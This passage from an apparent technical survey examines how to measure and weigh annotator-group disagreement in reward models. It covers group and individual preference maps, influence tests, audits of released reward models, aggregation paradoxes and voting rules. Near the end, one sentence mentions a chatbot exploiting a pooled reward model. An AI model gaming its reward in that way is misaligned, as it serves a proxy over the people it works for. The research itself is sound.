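Bootstrapping gives a more detailed picture. The researcher draws a new random sample of annotators from each group, allowing the same person to appear more than once, then retrains the models and redraws the map. After a hundred repetitions, each group is a cloud of points. Each map's orientation is arbitrary, so the researcher has to rotate and flip the maps to fit the first one before overlaying them. Otherwise even groups with stable positions would look scattered.

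These clouds show how precisely the data locate a group's reward model. They shrink as more people take part, but the range of opinion within the group does not. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) gives an example with simulated people from different centuries. The 16th-century population is three-quarters traditionalist and one-quarter reformist, and the 20th-century one is half traditionalist and half liberal. When these people ranked possible answers to a question about gender equality, the average correlation between two people's rankings was 0.74 in the 16th century and 0.08 in the 20th. A single point would be a fair summary of the 16th-century population, but for the 20th-century one it would fall between the two camps.

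Freedman represents each population as a distribution of individual preferences and compares populations by the earth mover's distance, which the report introduced for ratings. Two groups with the same average but different spreads therefore have a nonzero distance between them, as they should. The method requires a position for every person.

### Maps that start from individuals

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) object in *LoRe* that predefined groups can hide the variation within them. Their method, low-rank reward modelling, places each person on the map separately. It uses the same design as Mukherjee and colleagues' shared network, but gives each person, rather than each group, a set of weights on a few basic scores learned from everyone's choices.

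*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each person an ideal point, and one version of the model scores an answer by how close it is to that point. Every ideal point is a weighted average of a few learned prototypes. In a two-dimensional simulation, the method recovered the users' true ideal points well. But a weighted average can't fall outside the region between the prototypes, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model won't generalise to people whose true ideal points do. It would probably place them at the edge of that region, making people with unusual tastes look more ordinary than they are.

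If the learned weights are plotted directly as a map, the distances between them can be meaningless, because they depend on how the basic scores are scaled. Suppose that Ana's weights on two basic scores are (2, 1), Ben's are (1, 1) and Carl's are (1, 2). Ben is 1 away from each of the others. Now multiply the first basic score by 10 and divide everyone's weight on it by 10. Nobody's rewards have changed, but Ana is now 0.1 from Ben, while Carl is still 1 away. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) shows that any reversible mixing of the basic scores causes the same problem when the weights are unrestricted. LoRe's weights can't be negative and must sum to 1, which removes some of this freedom.

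The solution is to score the evaluation set with each person's reward model and compute EPIC distances between people, just as between groups. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) instead compares the learned vectors of 21 annotators directly and plots them with t-SNE, a technique that tries to keep close neighbours together. The gaps between clusters in a t-SNE plot are not a reliable measure of how far apart groups are.

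Once every person has a position, a researcher can test whether demographic groups form clusters. The test can follow GRASP, using distances between people instead of agreement between raters. The training never used the group labels, so shuffling them thousands of times requires no new models and takes almost no compute. In PRISM, however, members of a group could also cluster because they asked about similar topics.

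The preferences must also come from people. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses PRISM participants' profiles but has GPT-4o play the participants and choose the answers. If demographic groups formed clusters in that data, the clusters might only reflect how GPT-4o portrays those groups.

Existing data may not be good enough to place individuals at all. On PRISM, LoRe, by Bose and colleagues, had fewer than four training examples per person on average. Four choices between two answers have only 16 possible outcomes, which is little information for locating someone in several dimensions. LoRe still reported 71% accuracy on PRISM, compared with 62.5% for a pooled model. Eldagla and colleagues obtained lower accuracies and report that, according to their correspondence with Bose and colleagues, a bug in the data preparation had affected the published figures.

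Eldagla and colleagues' method splits each person's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal part. They applied it to 200 English-language annotators from Community Alignment, who had a median of 225 preference pairs each. The pretrained reward model they started from predicted 64% of choices correctly, and the shared part did 3 percentage points better. Adding the personal parts changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. In both Community Alignment and PRISM, a person's own reward model predicted their choices about as well as a model fitted to somebody else.

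The method can find individual differences when they are strong. Among 60 simulated people with contrasting tastes, a person's own model beat another person's by 40 points. Adding an artificial preference to the PRISM data raised accuracy from 54% to 83%. The method could still have missed weaker preferences, or ones not captured by its features, which all came from one frozen reward model.

A map of individuals drawn from these datasets would therefore show mostly noise. Groups could still differ on average, because pooling a hundred people's choices can reveal a difference too small to help predict any one person's. On a dataset of choices between AI-generated images, Chen and colleagues' model beat the previous best even with a single prototype for everyone. They suggest that strict instructions to annotators can erase differences between them. That explanation fits PRISM less well, since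 its participants rated answers according to their own tastes.

Clustering is a compromise between using a few predefined groups and training a separate model for everyone. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) compares several ways to cluster 30 users, each of whom gave 50 pieces of feedback. One method trains a separate network for each user and groups users whose scores correlate, which in effect maps the reward distances between individuals. The paper argues that these individual models are unstable when data are scarce. Its own method trains one reward model on the pooled feedback from each cluster, then repeatedly reassigns users and retrains the models.

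The resulting clusters may predict choices better than demographic groups do, but their members are harder to identify. Wu and Bodhwani suggest keeping the social labels for auditing and looking for hidden variation within each labelled group. They also ask whether these hidden dimensions stay the same across tasks and over time. A researcher could start by checking whether the same clusters appear when half the prompts are left out.

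### What the size of a cluster means

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* suggests clustering reward models when nobody knows the true reward. It describes larger clusters as "more likely to be correct, since multiple methods arrived at a similar result." This makes sense if there is one true reward and each model is a separate attempt to learn it, because successful attempts would end up close together while mistakes would tend to scatter the other models.

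Annotator groups with different values have no single true reward. If one reward model perfectly captures what a religious group wants from a reply to a bereaved user, and another perfectly captures what a secular group wants, the distance between the two models should be large, and both are correct even if a third group agrees with only one of them.

The number of points in a cluster also depends on how the researcher divided people into groups. Splitting Christians into five denominations might produce a cluster of five points, while Muslims remain a single point. Merging the denominations would make the cluster disappear without changing anyone's preferences. The number of points doesn't indicate the number of people either. On a map of religions drawn from PRISM, the many Christians and the few Muslims would each get one point.

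The argument does work within one group. Seven models trained on the same group's judgements, with different seeds and base models, are all attempts to learn the same preferences. If six were close together and one was far away, that would be a good reason to distrust the outlier. But if the six were built on Llama and the outlier on Gemma, the six might be close together only because they share a base model.

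*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* also suggests that what researchers learn by examining one model may apply to others in its cluster. This doesn't depend on a true reward, so it carries over to groups with different values. But it does rely on the regret bound, which was too loose to be useful at a distance of 0.35 in the worked example. Examining one group's model can therefore replace examining another's only if the distance between them is close to zero.

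## Judging whose preferences dominate

The distance between two groups' reward models is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show whose preferences dominate. To judge that, a researcher needs to compare each group's model with a reference, such as the pooled reward model or, better, the one a developer actually uses. The researcher can then ask which groups agree with the reference model and, separately, which groups influenced it.

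### When the majority wins

Suppose that 80% of the preference labels come from a majority whose members prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability 0.7. The other 20% come from a minority whose members do so with probability 0.1. The pooled probability is

$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.58.$$

With enough data, the pooled reward model ranks the two answers as the majority does, scoring $a$ about 0.32 above $b$, although the minority's own model would score $b$ 2.20 above $a$. If the majority were still four times as large as the minority but agreed less, preferring $a$ with probability 0.6, the pooled probability of preferring $a$ would be exactly 0.50 and the answers would tie.

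In general, let $w$ be the majority's share of the labels, and let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the majority and the minority choose $a$. The majority's order wins if

$$w\,(p - 0.5) > (1-w)\,(0.5 - q).$$

A group's pull is its share of the labels multiplied by how far the group leans. In the first case, the majority's pull is 0.16 and the minority's is 0.08. In the second, both are 0.08.

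A group's influence depends on its share of the labels, so a few people who rate many answers can outweigh a larger group. Careless work also reduces a group's influence. If half of the minority's labels were random guesses, its probability of choosing $a$ would move from 0.1 to 0.3 and its influence would halve. A group that has to read the answers in a second language could easily lose influence this way.

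Zhao and colleagues simply treat the pooled model as the majority's model, but with real annotators that needs checking for each kind of prompt.

The majority can also consist of different people for each preference. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of a pool in which 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, so training favours directness. The paper points out that the disadvantage compounds for users who are in the minority on formality, level of detail and style all at once. If all three preferences split 60–40 and were unrelated, about 6% of people would be in the minority on all three. But only 22% would be in the majority on all three, so training would go against most people's preferences on at least one.

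### Close to the pool without any influence

When the pooled model is added to the map, the group nearest to it may not be the one whose preferences dominate. For example, three groups choose between two answers, and 55% of their pooled labels favour answer $a$.

| Group | Share of labels | Chooses $a$ | Distance from the pool | Pool without this group | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 45% | 90% | 35 points | 26% | 29 points |
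| Centre | 10% | 55% | 0 points | 55% | 0 points |
| Right | 45% | 20% | 35 points | 84% | 29 points |

The centre group matches the pooled model perfectly because its preferences are average, and removing it does not change the pool's preference. Removing either of the other groups would reverse that preference or greatly strengthen it.

A group can also be close because it makes up most of the pool. If 90% of the labels come from a group that chooses $a$ 70% of the time, and the rest from a group that chooses it 20% of the time, the pool is at 65%. The large group is only 5 points away, and removing it would shift the pool by 45 points. For a single pair of answers, the relation is

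$$\text{shift} = \frac{w}{1-w} \times \text{distance from the pool},$$

where $w$ is now the share of labels from the group that is removed. Among groups of equal size, the ones furthest from the pool therefore have the largest effect on it.

A better test of influence is to remove a group's labels, retrain the pooled model and measure its distance from the original on the evaluation set. As with distances between groups, this distance has to exceed what chance would produce, which the researcher can estimate by removing the same number of randomly chosen annotators instead. The researcher can also compare how well the original and retrained models predict each group's held-out choices. If removing a group makes the model worse at predicting that group's choices and better at predicting everyone else's, the group's labels had been shifting the model toward its own preferences.

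Reweighting is gentler because it keeps all the data and only changes how much each group's labels count in the training loss. It also shows how large a change in weight would reverse which group's preference dominates. In the example with 0.7 and 0.1, the minority's order would win once each of its labels counted more than double.

Removing one group at a time can miss influence that two groups share. Suppose groups A and B each supply 40% of the labels and choose a given answer 80% of the time, while group C supplies 20% and chooses it 20% of the time. The pooled rate is 68%. Removing A lowers it only to 60%, because B chooses the answer just as often, but removing both lowers it to 20%. Groups that are close together on the map should therefore also be removed together. The Shapley value, a more thorough measure from game theory, averages a group's effect over every order in which the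 groups could join the pool. For seven groups this requires 127 pooled models, which is practical only if the researcher trains just the output heads.

### Experiments that change who is in the pool

No published study appears to have run this test on reward models one group at a time, but some have run similar tests. *Whose Preferences?* (2024) asked crowdworkers to compare how a content moderator should treat two sentences. Age, politics, education and LGBTQ+ identity all influenced the answers. Models trained on different groups' annotations had significantly different accuracy on the same control test set. Replacing the whole pool with one group is the most extreme form of reweighting, so this result shows that the choice of annotators can matter, but not how much any group contributes to a mixed pool.

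Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, reweighted a mixed pool and retrained. They wanted PRISM's raters to resemble the adult population of the United States in ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. They borrowed a lottery from citizens' assemblies, which draws panels at random but only accepts those that meet demographic quotas. One version of the training used a single panel of 145 people. Another kept every rater and minimised

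$$\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i w_i \,\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j} \ell_{ij},$$

where $w_i$ is rater $i$'s chance of being drawn for a panel, $N_i$ is the number of pairs the rater supplied, $\ell_{ij}$ is the loss on the rater's $j$-th pair and $Z$ is the sum of the weights. Dividing by $N_i$ stops people with many pairs from counting more than others.

They tuned language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters directly on these preferences and judged the results against 75 principles that a representative American panel had drawn up separately. Models trained on the panel's preferences did better than those trained on the reweighted raters' preferences, and both did better than models trained on all of PRISM without weights. The differences grew with model size.

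This is good evidence that the make-up of the pool affects a finished chatbot, but it doesn't isolate the influence of any one group, because all seven attributes changed at once. The panel's lead over reweighting is also a little puzzling, because Sana and colleagues prove that the reweighted objective equals the average of the panel objective over all the panels the lottery could draw. The lead therefore can't come from better representation on average. They trained on one panel, so it may partly be luck.

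Their quotas apply to each attribute separately, so a panel can have the right number of women and of Black members without having the right number of Black women. The lottery also drew from PRISM raters in every country, so a Black participant from South Africa could help fill the quota for Black Americans.

### Who chooses and who is well served

Kirk and colleagues asked who benefits when a particular group makes the decision. They let a random sample of people choose one of PRISM's 21 language models by its average rating. They then measured how well that choice suited a wider population, both by the model's average rating and by the chance that people would rate it highest among the models they were shown.

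Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of people to do the deciding, separately for the United States and the United Kingdom. Each sample had either 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from a nationally representative pool, or 100 people who were all male, all white or all aged 45 and over. They then looked at the results for everyone and for three subgroups: non-male people, non-white people and people under 45.

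Small samples were more likely than large ones to pick a model that suited people badly. When a sample came from only one group, people outside that group were usually worse off. In the American data, for instance, the population as a whole got worse results when only men chose than when a representative sample of the same size did.

The choices of the white-only samples seemed to suit the American population as a whole better than those of representative samples, but left non-white people worse off. White people are the majority, so an all-white sample presumably finds the majority's favourite more reliably. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the white-only panel.

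The study also found that no single model was most people's first choice, whichever group's preferences decided the selection. The most popular model among Americans won only 45% of the time when people saw it beside three others, where chance would give 25%.

Because the candidate chatbots stay the same while the people choosing among them change, this design isolates the choosers' influence better than a comparison of group opinions does. But the choosers could only select an existing chatbot, and training a new one on their preferences might have larger or smaller effects. The same design would work with reward models. A researcher could train each model on a different mix of annotators, have it pick the best of several answers, and ask people from every group to rate the picks.

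### Which groups released reward models agree with

Developers rarely publish who labelled their data, so outsiders cannot remove one group's labels and retrain the model, but they can measure how well a finished reward model matches each group's preferences.

Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, did this for seven open reward models. One of the data sources was OpinionQA, a collection of 493 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys, with answers from 60 demographic groups. Each reward model scored every possible answer, and Yang converted the scores for a question into percentages with the softmax function, the same kind of formula that turns score gaps into choice probabilities. The alignment between a model and a group is

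$$\text{average over questions of } 1 - \frac{\text{distance between the two sets of percentages}}{\text{largest possible distance}},$$

so 1 is a perfect match.

The level of alignment depended mostly on the model. On PRISM, alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across reward models. The order of the groups was more stable across models. On OpinionQA, the average rank correlation between two reward models' orderings was 0.67. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.42 for education, 0.30 for ethnicity and 0.05 for American citizenship. Alignment was highest with people from the South and people with less formal education, and lower with some religious groups and people with more extreme political views.

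The citizenship figure is less informative than it looks. If the comparison has only two groups, citizens and non-citizens, two models can only rank them identically or in reverse. An average of 0.05 results when five of the seven models favour one group and two favour the other.

Differences in the level of alignment may partly reflect the scale of the scores, which is largely arbitrary. Suppose 70% of a group choose the first of two answers. A reward model that scores that answer 1 point above the other predicts that 73% will choose it, which gives an alignment of 0.97. Multiplying the scores by 4 raises the prediction to 98% and lowers the alignment to 0.72, even though the model still ranks every answer the same way.

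Something other than influence could explain why the order of the groups is stable. A reward model that scores all answers about equally predicts a split close to 50–50. That is about 5 points away from a group that splits 55–45 and 40 points away from one that splits 90–10. Every such model would therefore seem to represent divided groups well and groups with lopsided opinions poorly, which would fit the poor results for people with extreme political views. A researcher could check this by flattening or sharpening each model's percentages to a common spread before comparing them.

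Even when a reward model really does match a group's preferences, we can't tell from the match whose labels caused it, because reward models also inherit values from their base models. Yang added a description of a group to the prompt to change whom the models agreed with, but the effects were very small, and most models matched the groups better without the description. Prompting is therefore a poor substitute for training a separate reward model on the group's judgements.

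### Gaps in agreement

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, ran a broader audit, covering nine reward models and nine attributes in PRISM. For each group $s$, they computed the agreement rate $\alpha(s)$, the share of the group's answer pairs that the reward model ranks the same way as the person who rated them. The agreement disparity for an attribute is the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups:

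$$\Delta = \max_{s,\,t}\,\big|\alpha(s) - \alpha(t)\big|.$$

The table gives these gaps in percentage points. The averages are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Attribute | Range over the nine models | Average | People in the smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8–16.1 | 11.6 | 3 |
| English proficiency | 4.2–11.1 | 7.7 | 5 |
| Location | 2.7–8.1 | 5.9 | 43 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5–8.4 | 5.8 | 8 |
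| Education | 2.5–6.0 | 4.4 | 3 |
| Age | 1.0–5.4 | 3.7 | 95 |
| Employment | 1.3–5.3 | 3.7 | 43 |
| Marital status | 2.0–7.3 | 3.6 | 21 |
| Gender | 0.8–5.6 | 2.5 | 20 |

Li and colleagues conclude that location, ethnicity and religion matter most, and that gender and education matter less. The training data also seem to matter. Two of the reward models share a base model but were trained on different preference datasets, and their gaps for religion were 14.9 and 9.9 points.

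The religious gaps are hard to interpret, because the largest gap among many groups tends to involve the groups with the noisiest estimates. PRISM has three Sikhs, five Hindus and six followers of folk religions. If a reward model agreed with every person 63% of the time, and each person supplied 41 independent pairs, the best-served and worst-served of the ten religious groups would still differ by about 7 or 8 points on average. If pairs from the same person had a correlation of just 0.05, the difference would rise to about 13 points, more than the average gap in the table.

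The religious differences were statistically significant for eight of the nine reward models, but the test treats every pair as independent. Shuffling people between the groups while keeping each person's ratings together, as GRASP does, would be a fairer test. Differences between the large groups, such as Christians and non-religious people, could well remain significant.

The other difficulty is that each participant wrote their own prompts. A reward model might agree with everyone 70% of the time about recipes and 55% of the time about controversial subjects. A group that asks about recipes in 80% of its prompts would then get an agreement rate of 67%, and one that asks about them in 20% would get 58%. The rates differ by 9 points even though the model agrees equally often with both groups on each topic. Agreement also depends on how united a group is. If 90% of one group and 60% of another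 prefer the same answer, a model that ranks that answer first will agree with more of the first group, even though it matches the majority preference in both.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues avoided the problem of different prompts by having a language model answer the same controversial questions as a member of each group, in at most 50 words, and then scoring the answers. Answers written as a non-religious person scored −6.33 on average, compared with −7.08 for a Muslim and −7.23 for a Buddhist. Non-binary personas scored lower than male or female ones, and American personas scored higher than Latin American or Middle Eastern ones.

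On the Bradley-Terry scale, the difference of 0.9 between the non-religious and Buddhist answers would correspond to a 71% preference for the non-religious ones. But no Buddhist wrote or approved any of these answers. The language model may have produced stereotypes, and the reward model may have scored them lower because they sounded stilted.

### Equal scores are not equal influence

Li and colleagues also propose a repair, Fair Reward Modeling (FaRM). It takes pairs of answers written in the voices of different groups and fine-tunes the reward model to give them the same score. A penalty keeps the weights $\theta$ close to their original values $\theta_0$:

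$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,a_1)-r(x,a_2))^2\big] + \lambda\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2.$$

For a reward model with 3 billion parameters, the average disparity over the nine attributes fell from 5.5 to 3.1 points. The model's RewardBench scores also fell, by 5 to 11 points depending on the category. Li and colleagues chose $\lambda$ using the test data, so the gains are probably somewhat inflated.

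A smaller disparity doesn't necessarily mean that anyone is better represented. Li and colleagues note that with $\lambda = 0$, the ideal model gives every answer the same score. It would agree with each group no more often than a coin toss and have a disparity of zero. They report that agreement rose for some groups that the original models had served badly, but could fall slightly for groups they had served well. A developer should therefore check every group's agreement rate before and after the repair, not only the gap.

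FaRM also can't resolve a real conflict. If the spiritual and secular replies to a bereaved user get equal scores, the model ranks neither above the other, which is the same result as pooling the two groups in equal numbers.

### What one score hides

So far the pooled model has had only two answers to compare. With three or more, its ranking can depend on details of the data collection that have nothing to do with anybody's preferences. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give this example of two equally large types of user:

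| Answer | Score for type A | Score for type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

A pooled Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their Borda score, the chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative, so the ranking depends on which alternatives annotators see. Even with unlimited data, the model puts type B's favourite, answer 2, first when answer 3 makes up 2% of the sampled answers and type A's favourite, answer 1, first when it makes up 4%. Before concluding that a group dominates, a researcher should check whether the result stays the same when the mix of answers changes.

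An option can win without being any group's favourite. Shirali and colleagues applied the same analysis to a survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned toward neither party each had a different pattern of answers. The third of the four options, the milder form of "unlikely", had the highest Borda score, although it was every group's second or third choice. A moderate change in how often each alternative appeared was enough to change the winner.

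Pooling can also override a minority that is almost unanimous. In another example from the same paper, 90% of users slightly favour answer 2, scoring it 1 against 0.5 for answer 1. The other 10% find answer 2 offensive and score it −10 against 0.5. The pooled model ranks answer 2 higher because 56% of all choices favour it. The average score is −0.1 for answer 2 and 0.5 for answer 1, so a model that maximised average reward would choose answer 1.

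Shirali and colleagues regard average reward as the natural target for a chatbot that has to serve everyone. However, scores learned from choices reflect how much a group's members agree, not how strongly they feel. Averaging these scores therefore gives extra weight to groups whose members agree, which are not necessarily the groups with the most at stake.

Nobody can compute that target from anonymous labels. The 56% in this example could also come from a population in which everyone chooses answer 2 with probability 0.56. The average score gap in that population would be 0.24 in favour of answer 2, whereas the gap in the real population is 0.60 in favour of answer 1. Recording who supplied each label makes it possible to distinguish the two populations, and Shirali and colleagues show that even knowing which pairs of labels came from the same person helps.

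With three groups, the pooled preferences may not fit any set of scores. Suppose three equally large groups rank three answers as 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. Then two thirds of people prefer answer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) illustrates the problem using a cycle with these percentages. Each preference requires a score gap of $\ln 2$, but the gaps from 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 back to 1 must add up to zero. If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, the best-fitting pooled model gives all three answers the same score, so people appear to have no preference even though every group has a clear ranking.

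A more capable base model won't necessarily help. Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model's avoidable loss has two parts, one from answers that its features don't distinguish and one from preferences that no single score can fit. Richer features reduce the first part but can increase the second by exposing more conflicts. In experiments with real preference data, the total avoidable loss was often lowest when the features were moderately detailed.

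In practice, reward models often don't produce the small score gap that theory predicts for an evenly divided pool of annotators, so a researcher may get no warning of the disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Annotators clearly disagreed about 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. On pairs like these, reward models still tended to favour one answer about as firmly as when annotators agreed.

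A small score gap did not reliably identify the pairs that annotators disagreed on. With ordinary Bradley-Terry models, the chance that a divided pair had a smaller gap than an agreed pair was between 0.44 and 0.49, compared with 0.50 for pure guessing. This was true even of models trained on every annotator's label rather than only the majority's. One likely reason is that the models favor general features, such as detail, even in pairs where annotators disagree about whether those features are desirable. Length was the most common source of disagreement in both datasets, so the preferences that dominate a pooled model may often be those of people who like long answers.

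*Diverging Preferences* also describes reward models that predict both an average and a spread for each answer. On the first dataset, such a model was just as accurate at predicting choices, and its score for identifying pairs that divided annotators rose from 0.46 to 0.62, which is still far from reliable. A wide spread shows that people disagree but not which people, so a developer would still need group labels to find out whose preferences lose out.

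For safety ratings, researchers can identify in some detail what a group loses. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, describe each text by which of 483 concepts it contains, such as a mention of ammunition. They then fit a simple model that treats a text as safe unless certain concepts, or combinations of them, appear. On DICES, these models revealed differences in what demographic groups treat as unsafe, including views that a majority vote would have hidden. Comparing the rules in a group's model with those in a model trained on majority votes would show which of the group's concerns the vote removes. The list of concepts came from a different safety dataset, though, so the rules can't include concerns missing from that list.

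## Deciding what to do about a measured disagreement

A developer can't decide from a reward distance alone whether to side with one group, look for a compromise or rewrite a confusing question, because different kinds of disagreement can produce the same number.

| Kind of disagreement | Example | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | One group likes short answers, the other likes detail | Let users choose |
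| Factual belief | The groups disagree about whether a vaccine is safe | Follow the evidence, and explain it in terms each group finds clear |
| Experience of harm | Some raters recognise a reference to lynching that others miss | Give extra weight to people who know the harm |
| Prejudice | Some annotators let a slur pass because of whom it targets | Record the disagreement, but don't train a chatbot to share it |
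| Misunderstood instruction | One group takes "unsafe" to mean illegal, the other takes it to mean rude | Rewrite the instruction and collect new ratings |

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, traces such disagreement to the data, the task or the annotators, and notes that these sources interact. For example, two groups may consistently read an ambiguous sentence in different ways. Disagreement caused by a misunderstanding can therefore exceed the noise floor in every test and still have nothing to do with values.

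*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) suggests correcting disagreement that comes from mistakes or unclear guidelines and preserving disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experiences. This is a good rule for collecting data, but it doesn't settle what to do with prejudice, which is also a personal belief. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) cites research in which conservative annotators were less likely than others to flag anti-Black slurs and more likely to label African American English as offensive. A researcher should record both patterns, but a chatbot should not necessarily act on them.

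Somebody has to decide which disagreements a chatbot should respect. According to *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024), researchers usually leave the limits of acceptable disagreement implicit, which makes them hard to contest. It would help to write these limits down before seeing which group falls outside them.

### Finding out which kind it is

The first step is to read the prompts that contribute most to the distance. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen disagreements from each of two preference datasets and listed the causes. Three of them then labelled 50 new examples from each dataset to check whether they agreed about the causes. Many of the disagreements concerned length, personal taste or whether the chatbot should have refused. Researchers comparing two groups could do the same, ideally without knowing which group preferred which answer,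 so that their sympathies have less influence.

It is better to ask annotators for their reasons than to guess them. In Community Alignment, annotators explained their choices. Annotators might give "too long", "this isn't true" or "people say this to my family" as reasons for the same choice, and each reason calls for a different response. But people rarely describe their own views as prejudiced, and some will make up a reason after choosing.

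Small experiments can test the explanations. Suppose two groups are 30 percentage points apart in how often they call certain replies unsafe. The researcher gives a random half of each group a clearer definition of "unsafe", and the gap in that half falls to 8 points. That would mean most of the disagreement came from the unclear instruction. Showing people a reliable source tests for factual disagreement in the same way.

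A researcher can test for prejudice by changing whom an insult targets and checking whether annotators become more lenient. Greater leniency may have another explanation, though, because the same words can do more harm to a group with a history of persecution.

### One model for everyone

Pooling judgements makes sense when people disagree because of mistakes, since the mistakes average out over more judgements. A single model is also necessary when the same decision applies to everybody, as with the moderation rules of a shared forum.

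The usual objection to averaging annotators' feedback is that the majority's views prevail. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) calls this perspectival homogenization, in which developers lose dissenting views and the system inherits the majority's blind spots. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) also objects to calling averaging "democratic", but accepts that developers can pool feedback in ways that preserve minority views.

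One way to respond to a measured disagreement is to change how much each group counts. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used language models to estimate how demographic groups in 131 countries would answer survey questions, then combined the groups in different ways. Weighting all groups equally came slightly closer to the real national results than weighting them by population. For one model, the error was 0.267 with equal weights and 0.275 with population weights, where 0 is a perfect match.

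This result is surprising because population weights should reproduce a population. It seems to have occurred because the estimates were worse for larger groups. Wu and colleagues warn that equal weighting is not a universal rule of fairness. Whether to count people equally or groups equally is a moral choice that can't be made by comparing accuracy.

### Protecting the worst-off group

In 2024, researchers proposed methods that protect whichever group does worst. The best known is MaxMin-RLHF, which looks for the policy that maximises the lowest group's average reward:

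$$\max_\pi \; \min_g \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_g(x,y)\big].$$

A small group then counts as much as a large one, so the majority can't outvote it. But preference data don't show which group is worst off. Suppose the religious group's model scores the spiritual reply to a bereaved user 1.39 and the secular reply 0, while the secular group's model has the scores reversed. Under the rule, the chatbot writes each reply half the time. Adding 2 to both of the secular group's scores doesn't change the choices its model predicts. But the religious group is now worse off whichever reply the chatbot writes, so the chatbot always writes the spiritual one.

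Measuring each group's satisfaction relative to a common benchmark avoids this problem. For example, a developer could estimate each group's chance of preferring the chatbot's reply to a fixed reference reply, then maximise the lowest of these chances. Adding a constant to all of a group's scores doesn't change its chance.

Group-robust preference optimisation, another method from 2024, minimises the largest prediction loss of any group, as Oh and colleagues describe it. It has a different weakness, which is that training would concentrate on a divided group even when its predictions could no longer improve. If a group splits 60–40 on a pair of answers, even a perfect model has an average loss of 0.67, compared with 0.33 for a group that splits 90–10. Subtracting the loss of each group's own reward model from that group's loss would help.

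Both methods also give a lot of power to whoever defines the groups. If a population is split finely enough, some tiny group will be badly off, perhaps only because its data are noisy, and either method will then prioritize that group.

### Voting over learned preferences

Freedman proposes an explicit vote in which a jury of learned reward models ranks a chatbot's candidate answers and a voting rule picks the winner. Each juror represents one person, but models of groups could vote too. Unlike pooling, this lets the developer see how every juror ranked the answers and which answer a different jury would have picked. Rankings also avoid the problem with MaxMin-RLHF, because adding a constant to a juror's scores, or doubling them, doesn't change the juror's ranking.

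The developer still has to choose a rule, and Freedman's simulation of people from different centuries shows that it can matter. She compared four:

- Plurality counts first choices.
- Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices.
- Copeland's method picks the answer that wins the most head-to-head contests.
- The Borda count adds up points for each position in the rankings.

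When all the jurors came from one century, the four voting rules agreed in seven of nine cases. When the jury combined jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, the rules agreed on one of three questions. On gender equality and on marriage, plurality and instant runoff usually chose the 16th-century jury's favourite, while Copeland and Borda usually chose the 20th-century jury's.

There were only three questions, and Freedman wrote the jurors' values by hand. The winners also depended on which 30 jurors served. On those two questions, the most frequent winner under each rule won with 41% to 80% of the random juries.

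Freedman prefers instant runoff because adding near-copies of an answer doesn't change the result, and language models often write several similar answers. She also suggests that a diverse jury would be harder for a chatbot to exploit than one pooled reward model. That is plausible, but jurors' models built on the same base model would share many flaws. A vote also ignores how strongly people feel.

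### A separate model for each group

A developer could avoid choosing between groups by offering each one its own chatbot. This works well for differences of taste but badly for factual disagreements, where it would give people different accounts of the same facts. It also can't help when a decision applies to everyone.

Personalisation doesn't remove the moral question either. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* points out that the hard part becomes deciding when personalisation is appropriate. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that pluralistic methods still set limits on acceptable views, and raises the question of whether communities have consented to this use of their data. Oh and colleagues add that a model tuned to a community could also produce propaganda tailored to that community.

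Ali and colleagues tested how a chatbot changes when it is tuned on one group's feedback. They recruited 1,095 people, almost evenly split between the United States and Germany, to rate replies to gender-related prompts. An uncensored language model wrote the replies, sometimes under instructions to answer as, for example, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. Participants rated each reply's toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias on five-point scales, giving 27,375 ratings in total.

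Groups differed modestly in how they rated the replies. The statistical model implies that if half of women would agree that a reply was toxic, about 45% of otherwise similar men would. If half of White participants would call a reply emotionally aware, about 59% of Black participants would. If half of liberals would call a reply emotionally aware, 56% of conservatives would.

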